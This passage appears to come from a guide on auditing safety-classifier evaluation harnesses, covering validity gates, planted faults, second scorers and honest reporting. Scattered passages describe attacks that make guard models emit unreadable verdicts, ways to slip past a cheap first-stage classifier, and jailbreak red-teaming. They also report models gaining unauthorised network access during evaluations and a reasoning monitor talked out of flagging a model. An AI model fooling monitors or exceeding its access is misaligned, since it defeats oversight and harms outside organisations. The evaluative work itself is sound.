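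A team that tests a safety classifier through a remote service can run such a pilot by sending the prompts in its calibration split twice. If 2% of the verdicts change, a gate that requires 99% agreement will only block the test.

### What to do when a gate fails

The harness should calculate the gates first and keep the score hidden until the run has passed. If a gate fails, nobody sees the score, so it can't influence the decision about what to repair. Zhang's analysis scripts similarly do not calculate the share of wrong programs until a signed file exists. The software also has to distinguish a failed gate from a crashed one, because a carelessly written script might otherwise treat a crash as a pass. The tool described in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) exits with one code if the evidence is insufficient and another if the tool itself had an error.

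The team then logs the failure, recording the date, the gate, the measured value, the pass mark and the versions of the harness and classifier. It looks for the cause in the stored inputs and replies, fixes it, and adds a control that would have detected it.

After a repair, the team should rerun every item, including those that seemed unaffected. Rerunning only the affected items combines verdicts from two versions of the harness, and the F3c fault shows that a repair in one place can break the scoring elsewhere. The full rerun must pass every gate again. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* registered an amendment for only a partial rerun after its gates had caught faults in the protocol. A partial rerun can be reasonable if runs are expensive and the fault is easy to isolate, but a classifier test with 1,000 prompts is usually cheap enough to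 repeat in full.

The report should state which gates failed, how often, and what changed before the run that produced the score. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) allows researchers to depart from a gate document if they log the reason, but an unlogged departure voids the gate.

Deciding what to do is harder when a gate fails for a reason that seems irrelevant. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Each of the two stages had 13 gates, and the second stage failed the one that required 320 valid samples and a single attempt at each step. All the samples were valid, but a local check of time-stamped files timed out three times, and Panossian repeated those steps. The software marked the stage "INVALID", but Panossian reports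 it as a valid study that found no support for the hypothesis.

The explanation is convincing, and the override did not preserve a favourable result. But a team with a positive result would have given the same explanation, and readers would have had more reason to doubt it. The gate combined two conditions, one on the data and one on the number of attempts, that needed different responses. With a separate gate for each, the plan could have specified in advance that a repeated file check needs only a note in the report.

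### Objections to gates

Gates are meant to limit the choices that researchers make after seeing results, but setting a gate also involves choices, including which measure to use. In Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated requests, the full ranking matched in 78% of cases, the top-ranked solution in 95%, and the order of any two solutions in 98.6%. With a pass mark of 95%, these data would fail on the first measure and pass on the other two. The registration should therefore name a measure that matches the claim. For example, a team that only uses the top-ranked solution has no reason to require identical rankings.

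Gates are also software and can have faults. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) studied a different kind of gate, which checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. No effect of the gates remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the strongest trend was in the wrong direction. In the cases the researchers examined, the fault lay in how the checking program summarised its evidence. To catch faults in validity gates, evaluators can break the harness on purpose, for instance by blanking one prompt in ten, and confirm that the right gate fails.

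A second complaint is that pass marks are arbitrary. Li and colleagues admit that their 0.02 and 20% are engineering choices. They recalculated the ten statuses with G3 at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and with several values for two other settings, and none of the totals changed. They could have gone further with G2. Mistral answered 113 of the 200 XSTest items correctly, and 115 would have passed G2, although the pair would still have failed G3. They also mention a G3 mark of 0.1 but did not include it in the comparison. At that mark, Qwen on TruthfulQA would fail and Mistral would pass.

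A safety team can avoid much of this by basing the limit on the release decision. If a difference of 2 points would change whether the team releases the classifier, missing and unreadable verdicts together must stay below 2%. The exact figure is still a judgement, but readers can check the reasoning. A result close to the limit is worth reporting whether it passes or fails.

Strict gates could also hide poor results. Some attacks make a guard model write nonsense instead of a verdict, and these attacks succeed if the operator lets such prompts through. A gate that requires readable output would then withhold the score because the classifier had failed. A developer might even set a gate that almost nothing can pass to avoid reporting a poor result.

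When a gate fails, the team should publish which gate it was, how far it missed, and the range of scores between the two default labels. If the stored inputs show that the harness worked and the classifier failed, the team should count the unreadable replies under its registered rule and report the result as the classifier's. Zhang commits to publishing the checks on the instrument whatever their results, and the 80% rule reveals an impossible gate before the run. None of this helps if a developer never mentions the test, because only a public registration could reveal the omission.

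Passing every gate rules out only the faults that the gates test for. In Zhu and Zhang's two failed runs, every request received a correctly formatted reply, and the recorded information about the model never changed. Gates that checked only these features would have passed a judge that was inconsistent on about a fifth of its rankings.

The TruthfulQA results in *Auditing the Audit* raise a similar doubt. Both models have an attribute effect of exactly 1.000, the largest possible value. If each answer counts as right or wrong, this means the edit made every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. A model responding to the content of the edited questions would be unlikely to do this on all 200 items, but software that inverted the scoring would do it every time. Li and colleagues say they replaced an earlier edit that inverted the labels. The published figures don't show whether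 some trace of it remained, and none of the four gates in use sets an upper limit on the effect.

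## Auditing a test harness before trusting its scores

Somebody with the stored data could resolve a doubt like this one by reading a few edited questions next to their scores. Most of a harness audit is equally simple. Whether the auditor inherited the harness from a colleague or received scores from another organisation, the audit requires the code and, for every item, the exact input, raw reply, verdict and label. An auditor who has only a table of results can look for warning signs but can't establish that the harness worked.

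An auditor reads test prompts and sees the classifier's mistakes, so the auditor should be someone who won't tune the classifier afterwards. Any new runs should use calibration prompts, because the test split can be used only a limited number of times.

### From the total back to single items

The auditor first recomputes the score from the raw outputs. A short program reads the stored replies and the original label file, applies the registered rules and counts the four cells of the table. For the invented test, the counts should be exactly 450, 50, 25 and 475. Comparing percentages isn't enough, because a harness that had lost 50 harmful prompts could still show 90%, from 405 out of 450.

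An auditor without the raw outputs can still check the arithmetic. A detection rate on 500 prompts must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so a reported 90.3% means the harness dropped some items or averaged several rates.

Next, the auditor traces a few items by hand from file to verdict, writing down the expected value at each stage before looking at the stored one. For example, the source file labels "how to kill a mosquito" as 1, which the dataset's documentation defines as "safe", so the harness should have stored it as benign. The text sent to the classifier should contain the whole prompt inside the right template. The classifier's score is 0.31 and the threshold is 0.62, so the harness should count the prompt among the 475. Ten items can be enough if they include awkward ones, such as the longest prompt, one with quotation marks or non-Latin characters, one whose call failed,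 and the last row of the file, where a misaligned list is easiest to see.

The third step is to read a random sample of all the outputs. Engineers tend to read only the errors, which can hide a fault. Suppose 10% of the calls fail and the harness records them as "harmful". Of the 500 harmful prompts, 50 then count as catches even though the classifier never replied. The other 450 produce 45 genuine misses, so an engineer who reads every miss will find nothing wrong. As with the known-answer controls, a random sample of about sixty items will very probably include at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of the test.

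### Planting faults

Reading outputs shows whether a fault is present now, but the auditor has to introduce a fault to find out whether the harness would detect it. Software engineers use a version of this method called mutation testing. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that they make small changes to a program and run its tests on each altered version, or mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if their output differs from the output for the original program. The share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are.

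An auditor can often alter a harness's data and calls more easily than its code. Suppose the auditor takes 500 harmful and 500 benign calibration prompts on which the clean harness reports 90% detection and 5% false alarms. They then pick 50 prompts at random from each class and plant one fault at a time.

| Planted fault | Detection | False alarms | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | |
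| Reverse 10% of the labels | 81.5% | 13.5% | The label file no longer matches its hash |
| Blank 10% of the inputs, which the classifier labels "safe" | 81% | 4.5% | 100 identical inputs |
| Time out 10% of the calls, recorded as "safe" | 81% | 4.5% | 100 verdicts without a reply |
| Time out 10% of the calls, recorded as "harmful" | 91% | 14.5% | 100 verdicts without a reply |
| Time out 10% of the calls, which the harness drops | about 90% | about 5% | Totals of 450 instead of 500 |

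The reversed labels work as follows. Of the 500 prompts now labelled harmful, 450 really are harmful, and the classifier catches about 405 of them. The other 50 are benign, and it flags two or three. Together this makes 407.5 out of 500, or 81.5%. With two classes of equal size and a share q of each reversed,

new detection rate = (1 − q) × detection rate + q × false-alarm rate,

and the same formula with the two rates exchanged gives the new false-alarm rate. The random choice of prompts moves these results by up to about a point. An auditor who has kept the list of altered items can look up their earlier verdicts and predict the counts exactly.

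If reversing the labels doesn't change the scores, the harness isn't reading the file the auditor edited. It may be using a cached copy or printing saved results. If blanking the inputs doesn't change the scores, the classifier probably never received the blank text, because the harness reads a different field or reuses old replies. A worse possibility is that the classifier received the blank text and still gave the right verdicts, which would mean the labels reach it by another route.

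Time-outs are harder to interpret. If only the first attempt times out, the retries should succeed and the score should stay the same, so the auditor has to make every retry time out too. Even then, a harness that drops failed items will report roughly the same rates as before, and the auditor can detect the loss only from the totals.

A harness that prints 81% without a warning also fails the exercise, even if its arithmetic is right. The 10% of calls missing is ten times the limit set earlier in the gates for the invented test, so the harness should withhold the score. It should also withhold the score for the blank inputs, and it should not start if the label file has been altered.

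Li and colleagues point out that planting faults requires somebody to know already which faults to plant. There is some evidence that the method helps anyway. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, who found that tests which detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, at least in the programs they examined. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a language model audited matched cases with zero, one or two planted defects. Its ability to report a particular defect differed between the one-defect and two-defect cases. An auditor should therefore also plant faults in pairs, especially if a language model reviews the logs.

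### A grader that changed what it was grading

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, October 2026) applied this method to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by looking up and changing records in a database. The study audited the part of the benchmark that decides whether the agent succeeded, which software testers call the oracle. When the agent finishes, the oracle compares the database with the state that a reference solution would have produced and checks that the agent told the customer certain things.

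Chen wrote eight checks. Five test whether scoring leaves the database clean, and three use cases with a known answer. Most of them also apply to classifiers.

| Chen's check | Equivalent for a classifier harness |
|---|---|
| Scoring does not change the state being graded | Hashes of the stored prompts, replies and labels are the same before and after scoring |
| Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | Two scorings of the same stored replies agree on every item |
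| The order of scoring makes no difference | Every item keeps its verdict after somebody shuffles the file |
| If the oracle crashes, it restores the state and reports the error | A deliberately corrupted reply produces an error and no verdict |
| The state that the agent left survives the end of the session | None for single prompts; relevant if the classifier monitors a live agent |
| An agent that does nothing, or only claims success, fails | A program that always answers "safe" gets 0% detection |
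| The reference solution passes | A program that returns the correct labels gets 100% detection and 0% false alarms |
| An accepted alternative spelling passes | "unsafe", "Unsafe" and "UNSAFE." all count as flags |

A program that returns the correct labels is a useful addition to the constant baselines because it also reveals reversed labels, provided it reads the labels from the source file and not the harness's own copy.

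To find out which defects these checks could detect, Chen planted seven classes of defect in the oracle, with 21 variants in all. One class left the database altered, for example, and another passed every agent. Chen tried each variant on the shop tasks, the airline tasks and an artificial set written for the purpose. In 57 of the 63 combinations of variant and task set, separate tests could show that the altered oracle behaved differently from the correct one. The checks detected 54 of these 57 and raised no alarm on the correct oracle. Because Chen invented the defects, this result does not estimate how many unknown faults the checks would find.

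All three misses came from the same variant, an oracle that suppresses its own errors. The crash check detected no crash, so it recorded "not applicable", and no other check flagged a problem. A classifier harness can miss errors in the same way if its code catches a time-out and continues. An audit report should therefore count "not applicable" separately from "passed", and someone should find out why each check didn't apply.

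The checks also exposed a scoring defect. τ-bench's oracle works out the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, but it never restores the agent's version. Its first verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own software uses that one. Chen's harness scored each episode again after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution, so an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

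Chen had already collected 4,320 episodes this way. Chen could not regenerate them because the provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions. But the harness had stored every action, so Chen replayed the actions on a clean database and compared the result with the reference. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

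The error didn't affect all agents equally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 98.0% to about 64.4%, which moved it from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus's score fell from 97.7% to 73.1%, but it moved into first place, although its lead over the next agent is too small to be reliable. A developer who knew the scores were inflated but trusted the ranking could still have picked the wrong agent.

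Two pieces of software that were each reasonable on their own produced this fault together, and Chen accepts responsibility for the second reading. Chen also tried the method on another agent benchmark but couldn't use it, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state. Classifier tests rarely have this problem, since the correct answer is a stored label.

### A second scorer, and a rerun after every repair

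Chen's replay served as an independent scorer, the fifth step of an audit. It labeled episodes without using the suspect code. Before relying on it, Chen tested it on 137 episodes in which the agent had run out of steps, so the faulty code had not affected their labels. The replay reproduced all 137 labels, and it matched all 33,402 stored database responses character for character.

To audit a classifier's test harness, someone who has read the registration but not the harness code writes a second program that turns the stored replies into verdicts and counts. The auditor then compares the two programs' verdicts item by item. If they disagree on 12 of the 1,000 prompts, reading those 12 replies will usually show which program is wrong, or that the registration is ambiguous. The second programmer shouldn't know the reported score until the program is finished, because they would probably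 stop debugging as soon as the numbers matched.

Two scorers that start from the same shortened inputs or mislabelled file can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement shows only that they count in the same way, so the hand traces and planted faults are still necessary.

The last step is to repeat the audit, including the planted faults, after every repair, because a repair can cause a new fault, as one did in *Auditing the Audit*. Keeping each planted fault as a permanent automatic test makes it possible to repeat the audit in minutes.

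### When the harness works but the probe reads the wrong thing

A harness can pass all these checks and still accurately report the score of a classifier that detects something other than what its developers believe. One independent researcher describes such a case in an informal online account, which is more useful for the checks it describes than as firm evidence. The researcher trained a probe to recognise when a language model believes someone is monitoring it. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored conversations perfectly (AUC 1.00).

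The prompts for the monitored conversations contained a tag that marked them as monitored. When the researcher deleted the tag, the probe's AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length hardly changed the AUC. The probe had been detecting the tag, so its score was not evidence about the model's beliefs.

The researcher recommends three other checks. The first compares the probe with a baseline that uses only surface features such as length and word frequencies. The second adds or removes the probe's direction in the model's activations to see whether this changes behaviour more than a random direction does. The third scores that behaviour with two separate rules, which have to agree. To confirm that a good probe could pass, the researcher tried a direction that other researchers had already linked to refusals. It reached an AUC of 0.97, against 0.59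 for the text baseline. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 points. The two scoring rules agreed with a κ of 0.77.

For a safety classifier, the deletion test and the text baseline matter most. A probe that fails the steering test can still detect harmful requests reliably, because detection doesn't require influencing what the model does, but the failure undermines a claim that the probe has found the model's intention or belief. An auditor could easily adapt the deletion test to check whether a probe has partly learned to recognise datasets, as Fomin's probes did, by removing email headers or stock instructions from the prompts and counting how many verdicts change.

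### Warning signs in a published table

Many readers have only a table in a paper, without code or raw outputs. If a system in that table has a false-alarm rate of 0.000 in every category, it may be very good at recognising harmless text, or it may never flag anything. Readers can usually tell which from the detection rates in the same paper.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 items based on the safety policies of eight fields, including finance and law. (The benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard model mentioned earlier.) OpenAI's text moderation service caught at most 7.1% of the unsafe items in any of the table's twelve columns, and none in five of them. A perfect false-alarm rate would mean very little for a system that misses so many unsafe items. WildGuard caught 77.1% of the unsafe finance items with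 an F1 of 86.5%, which is possible only with few false alarms.

A general moderation service may have a low detection rate because it has no category for insider trading, because its threshold is high, or because its calls failed and defaulted to "safe". Readers can't tell from the table which cause applies and would have to ask for the number of failed calls.

Where a table gives only detection and F1, readers can often estimate the missing rate. If half of the items are harmful, as in this benchmark,

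false-alarm rate = 2 × detection rate / F1 − detection rate − 1.

The formula gives about 1% for WildGuard on finance. It overestimates the rate if the printed F1 is an average over categories with very different detection rates, so it is best used to spot suspicious rows.

The smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 has one of those rows. Across all twelve columns, its detection rate is between 43.9% and 53.3% and its F1 is between 46.0% and 51.8%. Flagging items by coin toss would score 50% on both. The formula gives false-alarm rates of roughly 45% to 56%, within about 4 points of the detection rate in every column. Two nearly equal rates can mean that the model can't do the task, but the harness could also have used the wrong template or paired verdicts with the wrong prompts.

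The model in this row has an average F1 of 48.5%, against 42.3% for the version with 8 billion parameters. A coin flip would have beaten both, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 66.7%. Kang and colleagues cite the difference between the two models as evidence that smaller guard models are not always worse. None of the 19 systems reached 66.7% on code generation, and only one did on the items based on the EU AI Act. A row for each constant program would have made these comparisons obvious, and readers can calculate these baselines themselves when a paper leaves them out.

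### Keeping a record of faults

Auditors should record the faults they find, because a corrected score looks exactly like one that never needed correction. Li and colleagues call this record a self-audit chronology and recommend eight fields for each fault. Here is an invented entry for the case in which a fifth of the calls failed.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and class | H-03, failed calls |
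| Date and means of discovery | 12 October 2026, planted time-outs |
| Results affected | Every score from harness version 2.3 |
| Symptom in the reported numbers | 72% detection and 4% false alarms |
| Origin | Present from the start, not introduced by a repair |
| Repair and test | Failed calls now count as missing; a new test fails on the old code |
| Score before and after | Detection 72% to 90%, false alarms 4% to 5% |
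| Status | Fixed |

The status can also be "disclosed but unfixed" or "out of scope", with a reason. Li and colleagues consider an entry useless for auditing if it omits the symptom or the change in score, because readers then can't tell what the wrong number was or how far it moved. The chronology as a whole should state how many faults there were, how many came from repairs and which remain.

The third field is the hardest to fill in later. To list every score from version 2.3, the team needs a record of which version produced each score. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of every run, with the harness version, the settings, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. For a classifier, the settings include the threshold, the prompt template, the retry rule and the hash of the test file. The harness should log the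 values it used, since a configuration file shows only the intended ones.

### Searching 141,000 past runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past evaluation runs to find which had used a faulty setup. In some tests of its models' hacking skills, the instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had noticed. The review began on 23 July 2026 and within a day found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

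Anthropic could do this review because it generally stores the full record of such runs. In a later assessment, it reported that its search for runs with possible internet access had missed a set of them. Staff noticed this in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. A reliable log of which runs had a network connection would have made the search much simpler.

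Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a sensible control, but with only four cases, a search that detects just half of all incidents would still find all four about once in sixteen tries.

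Using a language model as the reviewer adds another risk. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on the incidents, and one kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A language model that reads the logs of a classifier test should work from inputs, replies and error codes, and the auditor should include some logs with planted faults.

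### Who should do the audit

The people who built a harness know it best and can audit it with the least effort. Chen's study shows that such self-audits can work, since the correction removed nearly 29 points from Chen's own results. But builders tend to test for the faults they already have in mind. A colleague from another team can do the hand traces and write the second scorer with little preparation. For a test with 1,000 prompts, this outside check is probably the best use of limited time.

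An outside organisation has less reason to want a good score, but it needs far more help. For one of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. So an outside reviewer can disagree publicly with the developer that gave it access. But the review also drew on evidence that Anthropic has not published, which other readers can't check.

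In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic's less trusted reviewers still need its approval to publish.

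Money is the other difficulty. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on philanthropic and public money. It also mentions critics who compare private AI auditors with accountants and want governments to do the auditing. Even when developers don't pay their reviewers, they still choose them.

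Independence doesn't prevent technical faults either. According to SC Media, Irregular, a separate company, later traced incidents disclosed by several customers to the same problem in one test scenario. The commentary suggests that customers should have a contractual right to know whether a fault found in someone else's test also affected theirs. A developer that buys a classifier evaluation could ask for the same right, along with the raw replies.

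Sharing a private test split with auditors also risks leakage, because the prompts could reach a classifier's developers through any additional reader. A team can reduce this risk by giving the auditor the harness, the calibration prompts and a random sample of the test records. The auditor can run the second scorer on the team's own machines, so that the full split never leaves those machines.

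## Reporting the result and what it can support

An audit can confirm the counts behind the hypothetical classifier's score, but most people who rely on the score will never see the audit. They will read a sentence or two in a release document, so its writer has to decide what to report with the score.

### What belongs beside the number

The table lists the information a reader needs, filled in for the invented test. We assume that two harmful prompts and one benign prompt got no readable score.

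| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Population | Single English prompts that users sent to the chatbot in September 2026 |
| Labels | Harm policy version 3; two people per prompt, who did not see the classifier's verdicts |
| Test split and its history | 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, one per account; hash published; opened once, for this run |
| Threshold | 0.62, set to flag 5% of 1,000 separate benign calibration prompts |
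| Counts and 95% intervals | 450/500 caught (87.1% to 92.3%); 25/500 wrongly flagged (3.4% to 7.3%) |
| Missing and unreadable outputs | No missing calls; three unreadable scores, counted as errors. Without them, 450/498 = 90.4% and 24/499 = 4.8% |
| Gates | Five passed at the first attempt; two (edited inputs, automatic grader) did not apply |
| Deviations | 1,000 calibration prompts instead of 1,200, after the team removed duplicates |
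| Harness | Version 3.1, with its settings and its record of past faults |
| Status | Confirmatory; plan registered in August 2026 |

Harness settings can decide the result. Leong varied the number of tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could use when it acted as a safety monitor. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3 returned no valid score on any of 100 prompts, because its hidden reasoning used up all the tokens. The limit at which half of the prompts got a valid score was about 46 tokens for benign prompts and about 117 for harmful prompts with an attack string attached. A harness with a limit of 80 would therefore lose most of the verdicts on attacks and keep most of those on benign prompts. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines alone moved coding scores by more than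 the few points that often separate the top models.

The status row is there because readers easily mistake a demonstration for a measurement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a complaint by the UK AI Security Institute that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, lack hypotheses and control conditions. Aengus Lynch, who led a study in which models blackmailed a fictional user, defended such demonstrations as a way to educate people about the risks. Both positions are reasonable, because one case of blackmail shows that a model can do it but is no evidence of how often a model would.

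### A poor sentence and a sound one

A poor report of the invented test might read:

> Our classifier detects 90% of harmful prompts with only 5% false alarms, so our users are well protected.

The arithmetic is correct. But readers can't tell which prompts the team used, where it set the threshold, or whether this was the first run or the fortieth, and nobody measured protection. A sound version is longer:

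> In a pre-registered test on single English prompts that users sent in September 2026, the classifier caught 450 of 500 harmful prompts (90.0%, 95% interval 87.1% to 92.3%) and wrongly flagged 25 of 500 benign ones (5.0%, 3.4% to 7.3%). We set the threshold beforehand on separate prompts and ran the test once. The run passed every validity gate that applied. The result supports our registered claim of at least 85% detection and at most 8% false alarms. We did not test longer conversations or attackers who adapt to the classifier.

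If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the population, the counts and the most important gap: "On prompts from September 2026, the classifier caught 450 of 500 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 25 of 500 benign ones, but we have not tested it against attackers who adapt." If the report also says what share of alarms are correct, it should calculate that figure using the harmful share of real traffic, not the 50% in the test.

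Exploratory results need different wording from pre-registered ones. If the team notices afterwards that the classifier caught only 41 of the 60 harmful prompts that mention a relative, it could write: "After seeing the results, we noticed that the classifier caught 68% (56% to 79%) of harmful prompts that mention a relative. We have not yet checked this on new prompts."

### Anthropic's recommendations

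Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It argues that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". The advice is about how language models respond to risky requests, but most of it carries over to classifiers.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic wants measurement specialists and experts in the relevant harm to design tests together. Anthropic also warns against using refusal rates alone, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but fail someone in a crisis. Developers should therefore measure how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. For a classifier, this means reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. Anthropic's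 *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks the same of researchers who apply for its grants, and also asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail.

Anthropic also wants tests with longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. The invented test covers only single prompts, so a team that followed this advice would need a second test in which the harmful request develops over several messages.

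Ryan reports that Anthropic sometimes disables the usual safeguards to measure a model's underlying behaviour, which creates its own risks. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. It asks developers who report results to check automatic graders against human experts, state the statistical uncertainty, and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

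Ryan does not make clear whether Anthropic also asks developers to pre-register, or to withhold a score when a check on the measurement fails. The measures Ryan describes would not replace either practice. A developer could validate the grader, publish an interval and document every setting, and still report the most flattering of ten analyses, and an outsider who reproduced the run would get the same number.

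### How laboratories report their classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. They also report that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

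The 95% is a score for the whole system, the model and classifiers together. If the system refuses 95 of 100 attempts and the model alone would have refused 14, the classifiers must have caught at least 81, and they may have caught all 95. The 0.38 points are the increase in the system's refusals, and some of the added refusals may have been correct.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack a classifier-guarded model for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that reliably extracts detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. But they attacked an earlier prototype, which refused substantially more requests than later versions. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a different system, so the two results don't show that a single system both withstood the attacks and raised refusals by only that much.

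The attack programme had a target fixed in advance. Participants had to obtain answers to ten set questions, and their pay depended on how many they got. One report seemed to succeed, but a fault in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues disclose this and do not count it against the classifier. That is fair for a claim about the classifier, but it would have to count as a failure in a claim about the deployed system, so a plan should state beforehand whether the test is of the classifier or the system.

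Readers can't repeat the production measurement, which needs Anthropic's private traffic. The paper also omits some details of the method for security reasons.

For the 2026 successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold by a clear rule, but they also used their test attacks to choose weights in one comparison, so those attacks were not fully held out. Their refusal rate of 0.05% again comes from private traffic. The figures 0.38 and 0.05 come from different traffic, and 0.38 is an increase over an existing rate, so their ratio does not show a nearly eightfold improvement.

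Anthropic's self-assessment method has the chatbot judge each conversation for safety right after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with a stronger prompted classifier. When its false-positive rate was 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of what the stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. Among the highest-priority cases, it caught 94%. Both percentages depend on the stronger classifier's labels, which could be wrong.

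These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not detection of harm. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 800, or 624. It therefore detects between 62% and 82% of the harmful conversations, depending on how many of the other 200 it catches. Any it catches among those 200 would count as false positives. This could easily happen, since Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. They are open about the comparison, but "detects 78% of misuse" would be a misleading summary.

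System cards, the long documents developers publish with new models, cover so much that a classifier may get little attention. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5's safeguards fire on "something like 5%" of a user's ordinary queries. Those queries go to an older model, which is less disruptive than a refusal. The figure is a useful rough guide for customers, but it lacks almost everything in the table above, including the population and the number of queries.

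*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of a later card, discusses an exercise in which teams worked on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold, CB-2. The threshold existed before the exercise, but Mowshowitz could not tell what higher number would have triggered it. Because people work on open-ended problems in an exercise like this, holding out test items has little meaning, and a rule set in advance is more important.

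### Attackers adapt

A test split contains attacks that somebody has already written. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, who finds it very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the specific settings tested. For a safety classifier, the problem is worse than ordinary change in the inputs, because some users deliberately look for prompts it misses. Attackers who can study a defence and adjust to it usually succeed far more often than results on a fixed set of old attacks would suggest.

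Cunningham, Peng and colleagues state this limit in their report on probes and partly retrained models, two kinds of monitor that save compute by reusing the main model's computation. About 2,500 of their harmful test prompts came from people who had attacked a different series of models without knowing about these monitors. They warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. They recommend adaptive testing before taking the scores at face value.

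Those 2,500 prompts had also been filtered to include only attacks whose answers an output classifier flagged as harmful, so successful attacks that the classifier missed are absent. This may make the test easier if the monitors also tend to miss those attacks.

In a two-stage classifier, an attacker can bypass the second stage by getting the first, which uses less compute, to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found that a chain of classifiers scored slightly better on a fixed test than its strongest member, but such a chain can still be easier to defeat than that member alone.

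A report should give the static score and the result of any live attacks separately. For the attacks, readers need to know how long people tried, what they knew about the classifier, and what would have counted as success. Finding no jailbreak in ten hours is weak evidence. Zero false alarms in 500 random prompts puts an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but even 3,000 hours without a jailbreak doesn't limit the attack success rate in the same way, because attackers don't choose prompts at random and others can copy an attack once someone finds one that works.

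### When a score expires

Ordinary traffic changes too. Users pick up new slang, the chatbot gains the ability to read documents, or a news event brings thousands of worried questions about poisoning. Leong points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal unless somebody labels new prompts, which rarely happens in real time.

One partial remedy is to watch the classifier's scores, which need no labels. Leong's monitor compares the most recent scores with a reference set from the calibration period, using

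D = the largest value, over all x, of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 70% of the latest hundred are, D is at least 0.2. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change in them and took a value that the largest D rarely exceeded.

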